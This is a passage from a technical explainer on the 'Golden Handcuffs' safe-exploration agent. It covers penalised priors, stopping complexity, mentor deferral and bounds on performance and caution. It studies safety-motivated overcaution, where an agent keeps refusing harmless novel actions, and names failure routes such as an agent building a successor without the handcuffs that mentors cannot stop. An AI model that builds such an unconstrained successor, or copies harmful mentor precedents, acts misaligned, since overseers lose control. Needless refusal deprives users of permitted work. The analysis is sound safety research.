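If L is 99, the formula divides every reward by 100 and then adds 0.99. A real reward of 0.8 becomes 0.998, the worst real reward goes from 0 to 0.99, and the impossible reward of −99 becomes 0. The threshold for calling a mentor moves from −1 to 0.98. Because the formula changes all rewards in the same way, whichever plan has the higher expected reward on one scale also has it on the other, so the agent makes the same choices.

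This version seems more honest because the agent has an ordinary prior for a reward signal that could be any number from 0 to 1. But the designer knows that the signal will never fall below 0.99, and the prior leaves this out. The agent therefore still gives positive probability to a reward of 0, which is impossible. The prior is still misspecified, although the agent now seems to be missing information rather than holding a false belief it was taught.

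The misspecification would disappear if rewards near 0 could really occur, perhaps because a sensor broke or because the designer was prepared to send them as a punishment. The agent would then fear something real, though it might exaggerate the risk. Ebtekar and Cohen's performance guarantee assumes that such rewards never occur.

Squeezing the rewards means the agent already receives almost the highest reward it considers possible. It is therefore named after "golden handcuffs", pay arrangements that make a job too lucrative to leave.

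### A prior over all computable environments

The agent can be cautious about an event that nobody listed in advance only if its prior includes hypotheses in which that event leads to disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore use a universal prior, which covers every environment that a computer program can simulate. They build on AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under such a prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments, weighted by the prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every one.

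The weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

One way to define the universal prior is to feed coin tosses to a computer as its program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x, which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* writes as

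M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x. Any particular 10-bit program has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and each further bit halves it. Another way is to list all the hypotheses ν and give each a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) connects the two by matching the set of machines with the set of hypotheses, and Ebtekar and Cohen move between them as convenient. In their version, the program reads the agent's actions and writes out observations and rewards, and it must respond to each action before it reads the next.

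Such a prior gives similar weights to a program in which the first press of a certain button leads to a reward of −99 forever and one in which it leads to a reward of 1 forever, because the two programs are about as long. The agent still avoids the button because its reward could fall much further than it could rise. If each program has a probability of 0.003 and the agent currently earns 0.8, the good possibility raises the expected value of pressing the button by 0.003 × 0.2, or 0.0006, while the bad one lowers it by 0.003 × 99.8, or about 0.3.

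### Measuring how new a moment is

No two moments in a long history are exactly alike, so an agent that avoided everything new would never act. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore use a measure called stopping complexity to separate striking novelties from trivial ones.

*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver. Telling her to leave a long road at the Nth exit takes about log₂ N bits. But "the first exit after the first bridge" is a short message however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver can't recognise that exit when she reaches it.

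The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at its end, without seeing what comes next. It is low the first time a siren sounds, because a short program can wait for a siren and halt. It is higher at an uneventful moment such as step 738,214, because the program has to count to that number, which takes about 20 bits to write down.

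This measure doesn't always match what people would call novel. Step one million has a short description, so it has a low stopping complexity even if nothing happens. The same is true of the agent's first few steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen also define a stopping probability, M_stop, as the chance that a random program halts exactly at a given moment in the history. It is at least 2^(−K_stop), where K_stop is the stopping complexity, because the shortest program contributes that much. A program that has halted cannot halt again later, so the stopping probabilities across one history sum to at most 1. At most 1,000 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, however long the agent runs.

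These ideas began as part of a theory of prediction. In *Universal probability-free prediction*, Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) treat a law of nature as a list of the observations it forbids, and a law fails when one of them occurs. A moment has low complexity if a simple law has just failed. Such moments are rare, so they think we can forgive a forecaster for being wrong at one of them. Ebtekar and Cohen use much the same measure of complexity to decide when an agent should not act on its forecasts.

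For ordinary strings, the total probability of all programs that output a string is within a constant factor of the shortest program's probability. Vovk and Pavlovic report a proof by Alexander Shen that the corresponding rule for moments is false. Mironov's (2026) LessWrong post *Failure of the coding theorem for randomized stopping machines* presents a similar result for machines that use random bits. A moment can therefore count as novel because many longer programs halt there, even if no short program does.

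### Why novelty lowers the predicted value

Ebtekar and Cohen's Theorem 5 connects the stopping probability to the agent's value. The proof uses a family of hypotheses, in each of which a fixed program, i, joins two others. The first, p′, is any program that simulates an environment. The second, q, is any program that reads the history as it grows and may halt. The agent gets the observations and rewards that p′ produces until q halts, after which every reward is −L.

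How much weight do these hypotheses have after a history h? A random program starts with i with probability 2^(−|i|), where |i| is the length of i in bits. Call this probability c. The bits of p′ are random too, so p′ generates h with the same probability, P(h), as the whole prior does. Finally, q halts exactly at the end of h with probability M_stop(h). The prior probability of seeing h and then suffering a permanent loss is therefore at least

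c × M_stop(h) × P(h)

To find the probability of a permanent loss given that h has already happened, divide by P(h):

P(permanent loss | h) ≥ c × M_stop(h)

The probability of the past record, P(h), has cancelled out. For any environment that explains the agent's experience so far, another hypothesis agrees with it until now and then predicts disaster. A long run of good rewards is not evidence against that hypothesis, because both assign those rewards the same probability.

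If the permanent loss occurs, the agent's value is −L, and if it doesn't, its value is at most 1. It follows that

V* ≤ 1 − (L + 1) × c × M_stop(h)

This upper limit on the agent's value is −1 or lower whenever M_stop(h) is at least 2 ÷ (c(L + 1)), so a mentor takes over at any moment that is novel enough. For example, suppose c is 1/4 and a siren sounds for the first time, when the stopping probability is 1/64. The probability of a permanent loss is then at least 1/256. If L is 999, the agent's value is at most 1 − 1,000/256, or about −2.9, and a mentor steps in. If L is 99, the limit is about 0.6, so the theorem does not guarantee that a mentor will step in.

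The same calculation applies when the agent adds a possible action to the history. If the action would make the moment novel enough, its value is −1 or lower. The agent acts for itself only when V* is above −1, and it then picks an action whose value is V*, so it never picks one that would create such a moment.

This meets the main condition for principled caution because it gives a reason to expect p to exceed the threshold when an action is unprecedented. It doesn't imply that the agent will trust familiar actions, and a mentor may also step in when the situation is not novel. Ebtekar and Cohen prove separately that V* falls to −1 or lower only a limited number of times on average.

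The constant c makes it hard to say how large L should be in practice. A stopping probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless L + 1 is at least 2 ÷ c. A penalty of 99 is enough only if the joining program i is at most five bits long, and a program that runs two others side by side is probably longer. If i were 30 bits long, L would have to be above two billion.

### Events that a mentor must cause first

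Corollary 6 turns the theorem into a promise about particular events. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history of actions, observations and rewards, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that does so. Adding an instruction to halt the first time E occurs makes the program longer by a constant number of bits. The stopping probability at E's first occurrence is therefore at least 2^(−K(E)) times a constant. Put this into Theorem 5 and collect the constants into a single number, C. If

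L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent, when acting for itself, never causes E until a mentor has done so.

In Mironov's example, the agent will never drop an anvil on its own head unless a mentor does it first. If the event happens without the agent causing it, a mentor takes over at the next step and can take precautions, such as shutting the agent down.

A single value of L covers every event below a certain complexity, so nobody has to think of the anvil beforehand, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions. But each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the penalty needed to cover it. If K(E) + C comes to 150 bits, L must be at least 10⁴⁵. An event that is easy to describe in English may also need a long program. For example, a program that recognises an anvil in camera images has to encode what anvils look like from many angles. And the penalty gives no protection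 against an event that leaves no distinctive trace in the agent's history, however harmful that event is.

If the mentors are short programs, E can be the event that the agent does something no mentor would ever do. By definition, the mentors never cause E, so with a large enough L, the agent never does either. This is less useful with human mentors, because a program for working out what a person would never do would presumably be very long.

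The guarantee prevents harm only to the extent that the mentors avoid it. If a mentor causes a harmful event while exploring, the agent may repeat it, because the protection is weaker once an event has happened. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study whether mentors can avoid causing harm, especially when they take over situations that others created. For example, a mentor who has never driven off a bridge may not know what to do when the car is already skidding.

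The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad. If no mentor can reach a level of performance E, the agent will not reach it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that those mentors are safe. This would shift much of the safety problem from the agent to the mentors.

### How well the agent performs

Ebtekar and Cohen's Theorem 1 compares, at each step, the value of letting the agent continue with the value of handing over to the best of its mentors from then on. It assumes that the prior gives the true environment a positive weight, w_μ, and that no real reward is negative.

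The number of steps at which the agent falls short by more than a small margin ε grows more slowly, on average, than T^(2/3 + ε), where T is the total number of steps. The proportion of such steps therefore shrinks towards zero. The agent may outperform its mentors, because it can combine what it has learned from all of them.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become informative. Ebtekar and Cohen also give an exact limit on the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one of its terms is

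4 × (L + 2)² ÷ m² × T^(2/3) × ln(1 ÷ w_μ)

where m is the probability of choosing the mentor in question when a stretch of exploration begins. Suppose L is 99, there are two equally likely mentors, and the true environment has a weight of 2^(−100). This term alone is then about 11 million × T^(2/3). Real values lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of squared shortfalls can never be more than T, and the limit adds nothing to this until T passes 10²¹.

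The number of steps needed grows roughly as the sixth power of the penalty L. A penalty of 10⁴⁵, which might be needed to rule out a moderately complex event, would raise the number to around 10²⁷⁹. This is an upper limit on the agent's losses, and the agent might do much better. But a penalty large enough to give a strong safety guarantee leaves only a very weak guarantee of performance.

The comparison with mentors also starts from wherever the agent is. If it is already in a trap, even the best mentor could do no better from there, so the shortfall is zero. R-max's guarantee has the same limitation. The Golden Handcuffs agent at least has some protection from traps, as long as its mentors avoid them and the traps are simple enough for Corollary 6 to cover.

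### When a hypothesis makes no prediction

Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. The probabilities that the prior gives to the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1, so the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the missing probability.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Under the usual definition of value, dying has the same effect as receiving a reward of 0 forever. If real rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and the agent avoids it. Subtracting 1 from every real reward makes death the best possible outcome, because it still counts as 0, and the agent then seeks it.

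A stretched prior is equivalent to squeezed rewards only if the designer also rescales the value given to missing rewards. In the stretched version, Ebtekar and Cohen count a missing reward as 0, which is the worst real reward but far better than the impossible loss of −99. The matching value in the squeezed version is 0.99. If the designer left it at 0, a missing reward would be as bad as the impossible loss. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their results to hold for any value between −L and 1 for missing rewards.

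They also describe a simpler variant in which a single "hell" outcome replaces all the negative rewards, and every reward after it is −L. A mentor could then step in whenever hell seemed likely to occur soon, instead of when V* fell to −1. The designer can also leave hell out of the hypotheses, let them predict only rewards between 0 and 1, and count any missing prediction as −L, so that the agent tries to avoid the point at which its hypotheses stop making predictions.

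Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give the mathematics for this last version in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They treat the missing probability as ignorance and consider all the ways of filling it in. An agent that uses a Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1, values each plan as if the worst of these were true.

In one example, an agent chooses between two actions at each step. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends instead. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each later step. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if the rewards lost when the interaction ends count as 0.

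The worst-case rule gives a different answer if the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst case is then that every missing reward is 1, which makes the risky plan worth 4/3, more than the safe one. If the missing rewards count as −99 instead, the risky plan is worth about −65. Assuming the worst therefore makes an agent cautious only if its list of possible rewards includes a low enough one.

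Wyeth and Hutter do not think that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism. They know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to coincide with a real chance of death, and they suggest looking for a principled way to distribute the missing probability instead. A designer who assigns −L to missing predictions is still deliberately making the agent pessimistic, even though no hypothesis contains an invented loss.

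### Approximating the agent

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen mention an earlier adjustment by Cohen and Hutter that defends against events a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They hope that neural networks, which some researchers think approximate this kind of prediction, could eventually be used instead. They report no experiments, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether any setting of L balances safety and performance acceptably. Even a working version might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

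*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what happens when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. A predictor can be accurate on average over its training data and still be badly wrong about actions that rarely appear there. An agent that plans with such a predictor will tend to choose actions whose value the predictor overestimates. This is a particular problem for the Golden Handcuffs agent, whose safety depends on pessimism about rarely seen actions.

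For rewards that total between 0 and 1, Suwandi shows that the error in a plan's value is at most

δ + √(ln 2 × k × η ÷ 2)

Here η is the predictor's average error over a training episode, in bits, relative to the ideal predictor. The number k is a limit on how many times more often the plan leads to a given situation than training did, and δ is the probability that the plan leads to a situation that exceeds this limit.

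If δ is zero, k is 10 and η is a thousandth of a bit, the error is at most 0.06, which is small enough for many purposes. But if rewards run from −99 to 1, this limit is a hundred times larger, about 6. An agent with a true value of 0.8 could then call a mentor unnecessarily, and one with a true value of −5 could carry on alone. Keeping the error below 0.5 would require η to be less than about seven millionths of a bit. The required accuracy increases with the square of L + 1, so a larger penalty makes the agent safer in theory but much harder to approximate.

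A designer could allow for the error by setting the threshold for deferring to a mentor higher than −1. Suwandi derives a threshold at which the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal agent would, though it would presumably also defer many times unnecessarily. Suwandi also constructs a case in which agreeing with the ideal agent about when to defer does not ensure that the approximate agent avoids the harmful event in a particular environment, so the higher threshold does not restore the full guarantee.

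## How quickly does the caution fade as evidence comes in?

An agent stops guarding against an impossible loss once the evidence makes the hypotheses that predict it improbable enough. How long this takes depends more on the details of those hypotheses than on the probability the agent first gave the loss. Three agents can each initially assign a 2% chance of disaster to a novel action, yet one drops its caution after watching 24 safe demonstrations, another after 451, and the third never does.

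### Mixing a false prior with an honest one

Statisticians have a standard way to describe a prior that is partly wrong, which goes back to work by Peter Huber and others. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write it as

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the prior the statistician has settled on, q is a "contamination", and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the statistician considers possible. The statistician doesn't know q and wants to find out whether the conclusions would survive it. The designer of a cautious agent uses the same formula but chooses q. In that case π₀ holds the designer's honest beliefs, q contains the impossible losses, and ε is the dose.

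Suppose some data arrive. Let m₀ be the probability that π₀ gave to those data, averaged over its hypotheses, and let m_q be the same for q. Bayes' rule treats the two components like two hypotheses with prior weights 1 − ε and ε, so the posterior weight of the false component is

λ = ε × m_q ÷ ((1 − ε) × m₀ + ε × m_q)

The agent's expectations are then a weighted average of what each component would expect alone, with weights 1 − λ and λ. *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) gives this result for the posterior mean.

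It is easier to follow the odds. Dividing λ by 1 − λ gives

λ ÷ (1 − λ) = (ε ÷ (1 − ε)) × (m_q ÷ m₀)

The designer sets the starting odds by choosing ε, and the evidence then changes them only through the ratio m_q ÷ m₀. If ε is 0.2 and the data are half as probable under q as under π₀, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:8 and λ falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. If the data are equally probable under both, λ stays at 0.2 however much data the agent collects.

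### Local and global sensitivity

*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) divides the methods for checking a prior's influence into local and global ones. A local method measures how fast a conclusion changes when a very small amount of another distribution, q, is added to the prior. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (2014) does this for an estimated dose limit. It mixes a second kind of prior into the original with weight ε, follows the estimate as ε rises from 0 to 1, and uses the slope at ε = 0 to measure sensitivity.

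For an agent's expected reward, this slope is easy to find. When ε is small, λ is about ε × m_q ÷ m₀, so the slope is

(m_q ÷ m₀) × (expected reward under q − expected reward under π₀)

Evidence against q shrinks the first factor but not the second, which grows with the size of the loss. Suppose the honest component expects a reward of 1 from a novel action, the false one expects −9,999, and the evidence has made m_q a thousandth of m₀. If ε was 0.1, then λ is now about 0.00011. By most standards the agent no longer believes in q, but q still lowers the action's expected reward by about 1.1, so the agent continues to prefer a familiar action worth 0.8.

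Global methods consider a whole class of contaminations at once. Berger and Berliner study how much the posterior probability of a set of hypotheses can vary as q ranges over such a class. If q can be anything, the probability is highest when q puts all its weight on the hypothesis in the set that fits the data best. In a world without randomness, some hypothesis that predicts a disaster at the next step always fits the past perfectly, as in the proof of Theorem 5. If q puts all its weight on that hypothesis, m_q is 1, while m₀ can't be more than 1, so λ is at least ε. The highest possible posterior probability of a disaster at the next step therefore never falls below ε, however long the record of good rewards.

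This worst case is a little unfair because the q that achieves it changes at every step. If a designer fixed any one of these contaminations in advance, the agent would refute it as soon as the disaster it predicted did not happen. Statisticians usually avoid the problem by restricting q, for example to distributions with a single peak. The Golden Handcuffs agent's universal prior has no such restriction and includes a disaster hypothesis for every moment, though the weights are fixed in advance.

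More data can even make a posterior more sensitive to small changes in the prior. Researchers noticed this in early work on these slopes, according to *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019). Suppose the honest prior spreads its weight evenly over loss rates from 0 to 1. It gives n loss-free trials in a row a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 1). A contamination q under which losses never happen gives the same record a probability of 1. The ratio of the two probabilities, m_q ÷ m₀, is n + 1, so after 999 loss-free trials a trace of this reassuring q affects the posterior a thousand times as much as it did at the start.

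### Losses without a limit

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes an extreme form of the same problem. When people are unsure about a system's basic structure, extreme outcomes remain more probable than they would be if the structure were known, even after Bayesian learning.

A standard example is a quantity that follows a bell curve. If someone knows the spread of the curve, the probability of an extreme value falls faster than exponentially with its distance from the middle. If they have to estimate the spread from a finite sample, they must allow for having underestimated it, and the probability falls only as a power of the distance. A larger sample makes the probability fall faster, but still only as a power of the distance. If the damage rises quickly enough with distance, rare extremes dominate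 the expected loss. Weitzman concludes that this can readily outweigh discounting.

A simpler calculation shows why learning may not reduce the agent's caution. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a loss of 10, 1 in 10,000 to a loss of 100, 1 in 100,000 to a loss of 1,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 0.01 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If evidence made each loss a million times less probable, the total would still be infinite, and the agent would be as cautious as before.

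The economist Nordhaus notes that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail. A finite penalty limits the exposure. If the agent assigns no probability to losses greater than L, it will always stop being cautious about an action once the probability of loss is small enough. The larger L is, the smaller that probability has to be.

### Watching someone else try it

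The agent in the earlier example refuses a novel action while p, the probability it assigns to a loss of 99, is above 0.002. Suppose p starts at 0.02 and the agent watches a mentor who takes the action repeatedly and receives 1 each time.

One way to get that starting value is to give a weight of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the loss occurs at random 10% of the time, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that it never occurs. After n safe demonstrations, m_q is 0.9ⁿ and m₀ is 1. The agent will take the novel action when λ falls below 0.02, which means the odds must fall from 1:4 to below 1:49. That requires 0.9ⁿ to be less than 4/49, which first happens at the 24th demonstration.

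Other combinations of weight and loss frequency can give the same 2%. If the agent gives a weight of 0.02 to a loss that strikes every time, one demonstration ends its caution. If it gives a weight of 0.5 to a loss that strikes 4% of the time, that takes 73 demonstrations. Rare losses take longer to disprove, so a designer who wants caution to last would do better to make the agent fairly confident of a rare loss than slightly suspicious of one that strikes every time.

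Alternatively, the prior could spread its weight over every possible loss rate. A convenient choice is the Beta(1, 49) distribution, which favours low rates and has an average of 0.02. After n safe demonstrations, the probability of a loss on the next try is

p = 1 ÷ (50 + n)

which is below 0.002 only from the 451st demonstration. The evidence quickly eliminates the high loss rates and leaves the low ones, which it can hardly distinguish from zero. After 400 demonstrations, the agent is about 99% sure that the rate is below 1%, but p is still 1 in 450.

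*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives an example of the same slow decline. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started with equal weight on all rates and believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. His formula gave a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would not rise the next day. If a novel action had paid off every day for that long, an agent that reasoned like Laplace would still refuse it if it feared a loss of more than about 365,000.

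Hutter also describes a remedy, giving some weight to the hypothesis that there are no exceptions. If that hypothesis gets half the weight and the other half remains evenly spread, the probability of an exception after n cases falls to 1 ÷ (n + 2)². For the novel action, a designer could put half the weight on "the loss never happens" and the other half on a Beta(1, 24) distribution, so p again starts at 0.02. The agent then needs 74 demonstrations.

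The following table gives the number of safe demonstrations that each agent needs before it takes the novel action.

| Prior, with p starting at 0.02 | L = 99 | L = 999 | L = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.2 on a 10% loss rate, 0.8 on no loss | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| Half on no loss, half spread over all rates | 74 | 311 | 1,060 |
| All spread over all rates | 451 | 4,951 | 49,951 |
| Loss only when the agent itself acts | never | never | never |

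Multiplying the penalty by ten adds 22 demonstrations in the first row and multiplies their number by about ten in the third. The duration of the caution grows with the logarithm of L in the first row, roughly with the square root of L in the second, and with L itself in the third. An engineer who tested only the first kind of prior might conclude that a much larger penalty barely prolongs the caution.

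In the last row, the feared loss occurs only when the agent itself takes the novel action. A mentor's success is then equally probable under both components, so the ratio m_q ÷ m₀ stays at 1 and p stays at 0.02. Only the agent's own attempts could change p, and it makes none. The Golden Handcuffs agent has some protection against this deadlock, because its history lists actions, observations and rewards but not who chose each action. A hypothesis can distinguish the mentor's actions from the agent's only if something else in the history identifies the mentor, such as a distinctively human way of doing things.

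### A limit on total fear

Hutter gives a short proof that fear of an impossible event must run out if the prior includes the truth. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the agent gives to a loss at each successive trial. The probability it gave at the outset to n trials without a loss is the product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The true environment has a weight of w_μ and makes a loss-free record certain, so this product can never fall below w_μ. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that p is never more than −ln(1 − p), gives

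p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … ≤ ln(1 ÷ w_μ)

The agent can spread this total over a few very fearful steps or many slightly fearful ones, but can't exceed the limit. In the first row of the table, w_μ is 0.8 and the limit is 0.223, so at most 111 demonstrations could leave p at 0.002 or more. The actual number was 24 because p fell steeply. In the second row, the limit is ln 2, or 0.693, and the total is about 0.691.

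The limit doesn't apply to the Beta prior in the third row, which spreads its weight over a continuous range of rates and puts none on the true rate of exactly zero. In this narrow sense it is a truth-excluding prior, although its predictions keep getting closer to the truth. Since w_μ is zero, ln(1 ÷ w_μ) is infinite. The sum 1/50 + 1/51 + 1/52 + … grows without end, though only logarithmically, and Hutter finds the same logarithmic growth in prediction error for continuous families of hypotheses in general. A designer who wants to guarantee that the agent's total fear is finite must therefore put some weight on the exact hypothesis that the loss never occurs.

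Ebtekar and Cohen extend the limit to worlds with randomness and to forecasts further ahead. In their Lemma 2, α(t, t + s) is the probability that the agent, at step t, gives to an impossible event at step t + s. The expected sum of these forecasts over all t is at most

s × ln(1 ÷ w_μ)

For s = 1, the proof compares three predictors: the true environment, the agent's prior, and an edited prior that rules out the impossible event at the next step. Because the event never happens, the edited prior gives higher probabilities than the original to what does happen. If we score each predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave, the edited prior's expected lead over the original is at least the expected sum of the forecasts. No predictor can score higher on average than the true environment, whose lead over the agent's prior is at most ln(1 ÷ w_μ) because the prior always gives an outcome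 at least w_μ times its true probability. The expected sum of the forecasts is therefore also at most ln(1 ÷ w_μ).

Forecasts made several steps ahead overlap, so Ebtekar and Cohen sort them into groups. If s is 3, one group contains the forecasts made at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on, and the other two follow the same pattern starting at steps 1 and 2. Within a group, each forecast is settled by the time the next one is made. The argument for s = 1 therefore applies to each group, and adding the three results gives 3 × ln(1 ÷ w_μ).

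Lemma 2 covers only forecasts of what will happen if the agent keeps following its actual policy, so it doesn't limit the agent's caution about actions that this policy never takes.

### How often the agent calls a mentor

The Golden Handcuffs agent hands control to a mentor when its best plan has a value of −1 or less. This requires the agent's forecasts of a loss, averaged over future steps with the usual discounting, to be at least 1/L.

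Theorem 3 counts how often this can happen. If a quantity is at least 1 ÷ L on some number of steps, that number is at most L times the sum of the quantity over all steps. Lemma 2 limits the sum for each distance ahead, and averaging those distances with the discount weights gives 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The expected number of steps on which the value is −1 or less is therefore at most

L × ln(1 ÷ w_μ) ÷ (1 − γ)

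The proof uses the value of the policy the agent is actually following, and the agent's best plan must look at least as good as that policy. The theorem therefore limits how often the agent calls a mentor, but not how often it refuses an action. An agent with a good familiar action can keep refusing a harmless novel one without ever calling for help.

The limit depends heavily on L. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the true environment has a weight of 2^(−100), so ln(1 ÷ w_μ) is about 69. If L is 99, the agent makes at most about 690,000 safety calls on average over its life, which is about eight days of calls at one decision a second.

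To guard against an event whose description takes 30 bits, L must be at least 2^(30 + C), where C is the unknown constant in Corollary 6. Even if C were zero, L would be about a billion and the limit would be about 7.4 trillion calls, or about 236,000 years at one decision a second. Each additional bit in the event's description or in C doubles the limit. Protecting against more complicated events therefore proportionally weakens the guarantee that the agent will ever work alone.

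These figures are upper bounds, so the agent may call far less often. The agent in the first row of the table, for example, needed only 24 demonstrations with a penalty of 99 and 68 with a penalty of 9,999, while its limit on total fear allows up to 111 and about 11,000. Nobody knows how close the Golden Handcuffs agent would come to its limit in a realistic environment. Cohen and Hutter had earlier proved that their agent's probability of deferring tends to zero, but they gave no rate.

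One way to lower the limit without reducing L is to make the agent less patient. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the limit is ten times lower. The protection against novel events stays the same, because a permanent loss starting now has a value of −L under any discount factor. The drawback is that the agent gives less weight to the future.

The other way is to raise w_μ. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting a mentor take the first N actions and using the resulting posterior as a new prior, which could give the truth a much larger weight. If that weight rose from 2^(−100) to one half, the limit for L = 99 would drop from 690,000 to about 6,900. This won't always work, because a false hypothesis that agrees with the truth about everything the mentor does keeps its weight relative to the truth, and it may be the very hypothesis that makes the agent call for help later. Cohen and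 Hutter do show that the chance of the truth's weight ever falling to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten.

### Confidence about the whole future

The limit in Lemma 2 grows with s, so it doesn't help with the claim that no loss will ever occur. An agent with a universal prior approaches certainty about that claim, but extremely slowly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, prove this for a predictor that observes a computable sequence of objects and estimates the probability that all ravens are black. Ebtekar and Cohen note the same problem with the claim that all future rewards will be non-negative.

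After t observations, a program that reproduces the true sequence up to some later step n and then outputs a white raven still agrees with all the data. Its length is that of a program for the true sequence, plus K(n), the number of bits needed to describe n, plus a constant. The predictor therefore still assigns a future white raven a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), where n can be the simplest number greater than t. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, 10^(10^100) takes only a few characters to write, so the hypothesis that a white raven will appear at exactly that step has non-negligible weight, and no observer will last long enough to refute it.

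No program can calculate, for every k, a step T(k) by which the doubt is sure to have fallen below 2^(−k). If one could, T(k) would have a short description, consisting of the program and k, and k takes only a little more than log₂ k bits to write down. The hypothesis of a white raven just after step T(k) would then have a weight not far below 1 ÷ k, which for large k is vastly more than 2^(−k). The doubt at that step would therefore be too large, contradicting the definition of T(k).

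Because of discounting, losses that the agent expects in the remote future have almost no effect on what it does. If γ is 0.99 and L is 99, a permanent loss that starts 2,000 steps from now lowers the agent's value by less than a millionth. Such a loss could still change the behavior of an agent that weighted all future rewards equally.

The caution doesn't fade steadily, because a good reward can make an agent more fearful if it rules out a reassuring hypothesis. Leike and Hutter give a similar example in which seeing a black raven makes it less likely that all ravens are black. The prior gives a weight of one half to an endless series of objects that are neither black nor ravens, one quarter to an endless series of black ravens, and almost one quarter to one black raven followed by white ravens forever. At first, the predictor is at least 75% sure that all ravens are black. Seeing a black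 raven eliminates the first series, which contains no ravens, and confidence drops to about 50%. Under the standard universal prior, such setbacks never stop, but only finitely many occur if the prior is rescaled so that its predictions always sum to one.

For a computable sequence, the probability that the agent assigns to a surprise at step t is 2^(−K(t)), up to a constant factor, where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs t. The agent is therefore somewhat more cautious at round-numbered steps, because short programs can output those numbers.

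### What a precedent is worth

Corollary 6 says that, with a large enough penalty, the agent never causes an event E until a mentor has done so. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a version for events that have already happened. If the agent's own action makes E happen for the nth time, then

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

If L is just large enough to prevent the first occurrence, the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is about 5 when n is 2, so the ban ends after a single precedent. If L is a thousand times larger, the agent can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences. If L is a million times larger, it can't cause any of roughly the first 6,300. Once the ban ends, the agent can cause E, but will do so only if E is part of its best plan.

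The formula comes from the length of a description. To pick out the nth occurrence of E, a program needs to recognise E and count to n, and the number n costs about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂(n + 1) bits. The universal prior therefore contains a hypothesis that disaster will follow the nth occurrence, for every n, with a weight roughly proportional to

1 ÷ (n × (log₂(n + 1))²)

Each safe occurrence rules out only one of these hypotheses, and all the later ones remain. These weights have a finite sum, as the limit on total fear requires, but they shrink so slowly that the number of precedents needed grows almost in proportion to L. The Golden Handcuffs agent's caution about a particular event is therefore much closer to the third row of the table than to the first. A designer who makes the penalty ten times larger will probably need several times as many demonstrations of every useful novelty.

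A precedent also counts only for the event it belongs to. If a mentor has driven across a bridge a hundred times in good weather but has never crossed one in a storm, the agent treats crossing in a storm as a separate event with no precedent. If the storm adds ten bits to the event's description, L must be about a thousand times larger to cover it.

Harmful precedents weaken the ban in the same way as useful ones. With a penalty a thousand times the minimum, the corollary no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid spilling a dangerous chemical once careless mentors have spilled it 36 times.

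## Can a prior keep an agent cautious permanently?

Under most of the priors considered so far, an agent that watches enough safe demonstrations eventually stops being cautious about a harmless action. The exception is a prior under which the agent expects a loss only when it acts itself, because a mentor's success is no evidence against that belief. A designer who wants permanent caution can build on this exception by keeping the agent from ever collecting evidence against its belief. The designer could also leave the hypotheses that such evidence would support out of the prior, or make the prior so strong that evidence hardly changes it.

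### A prior that punishes every departure

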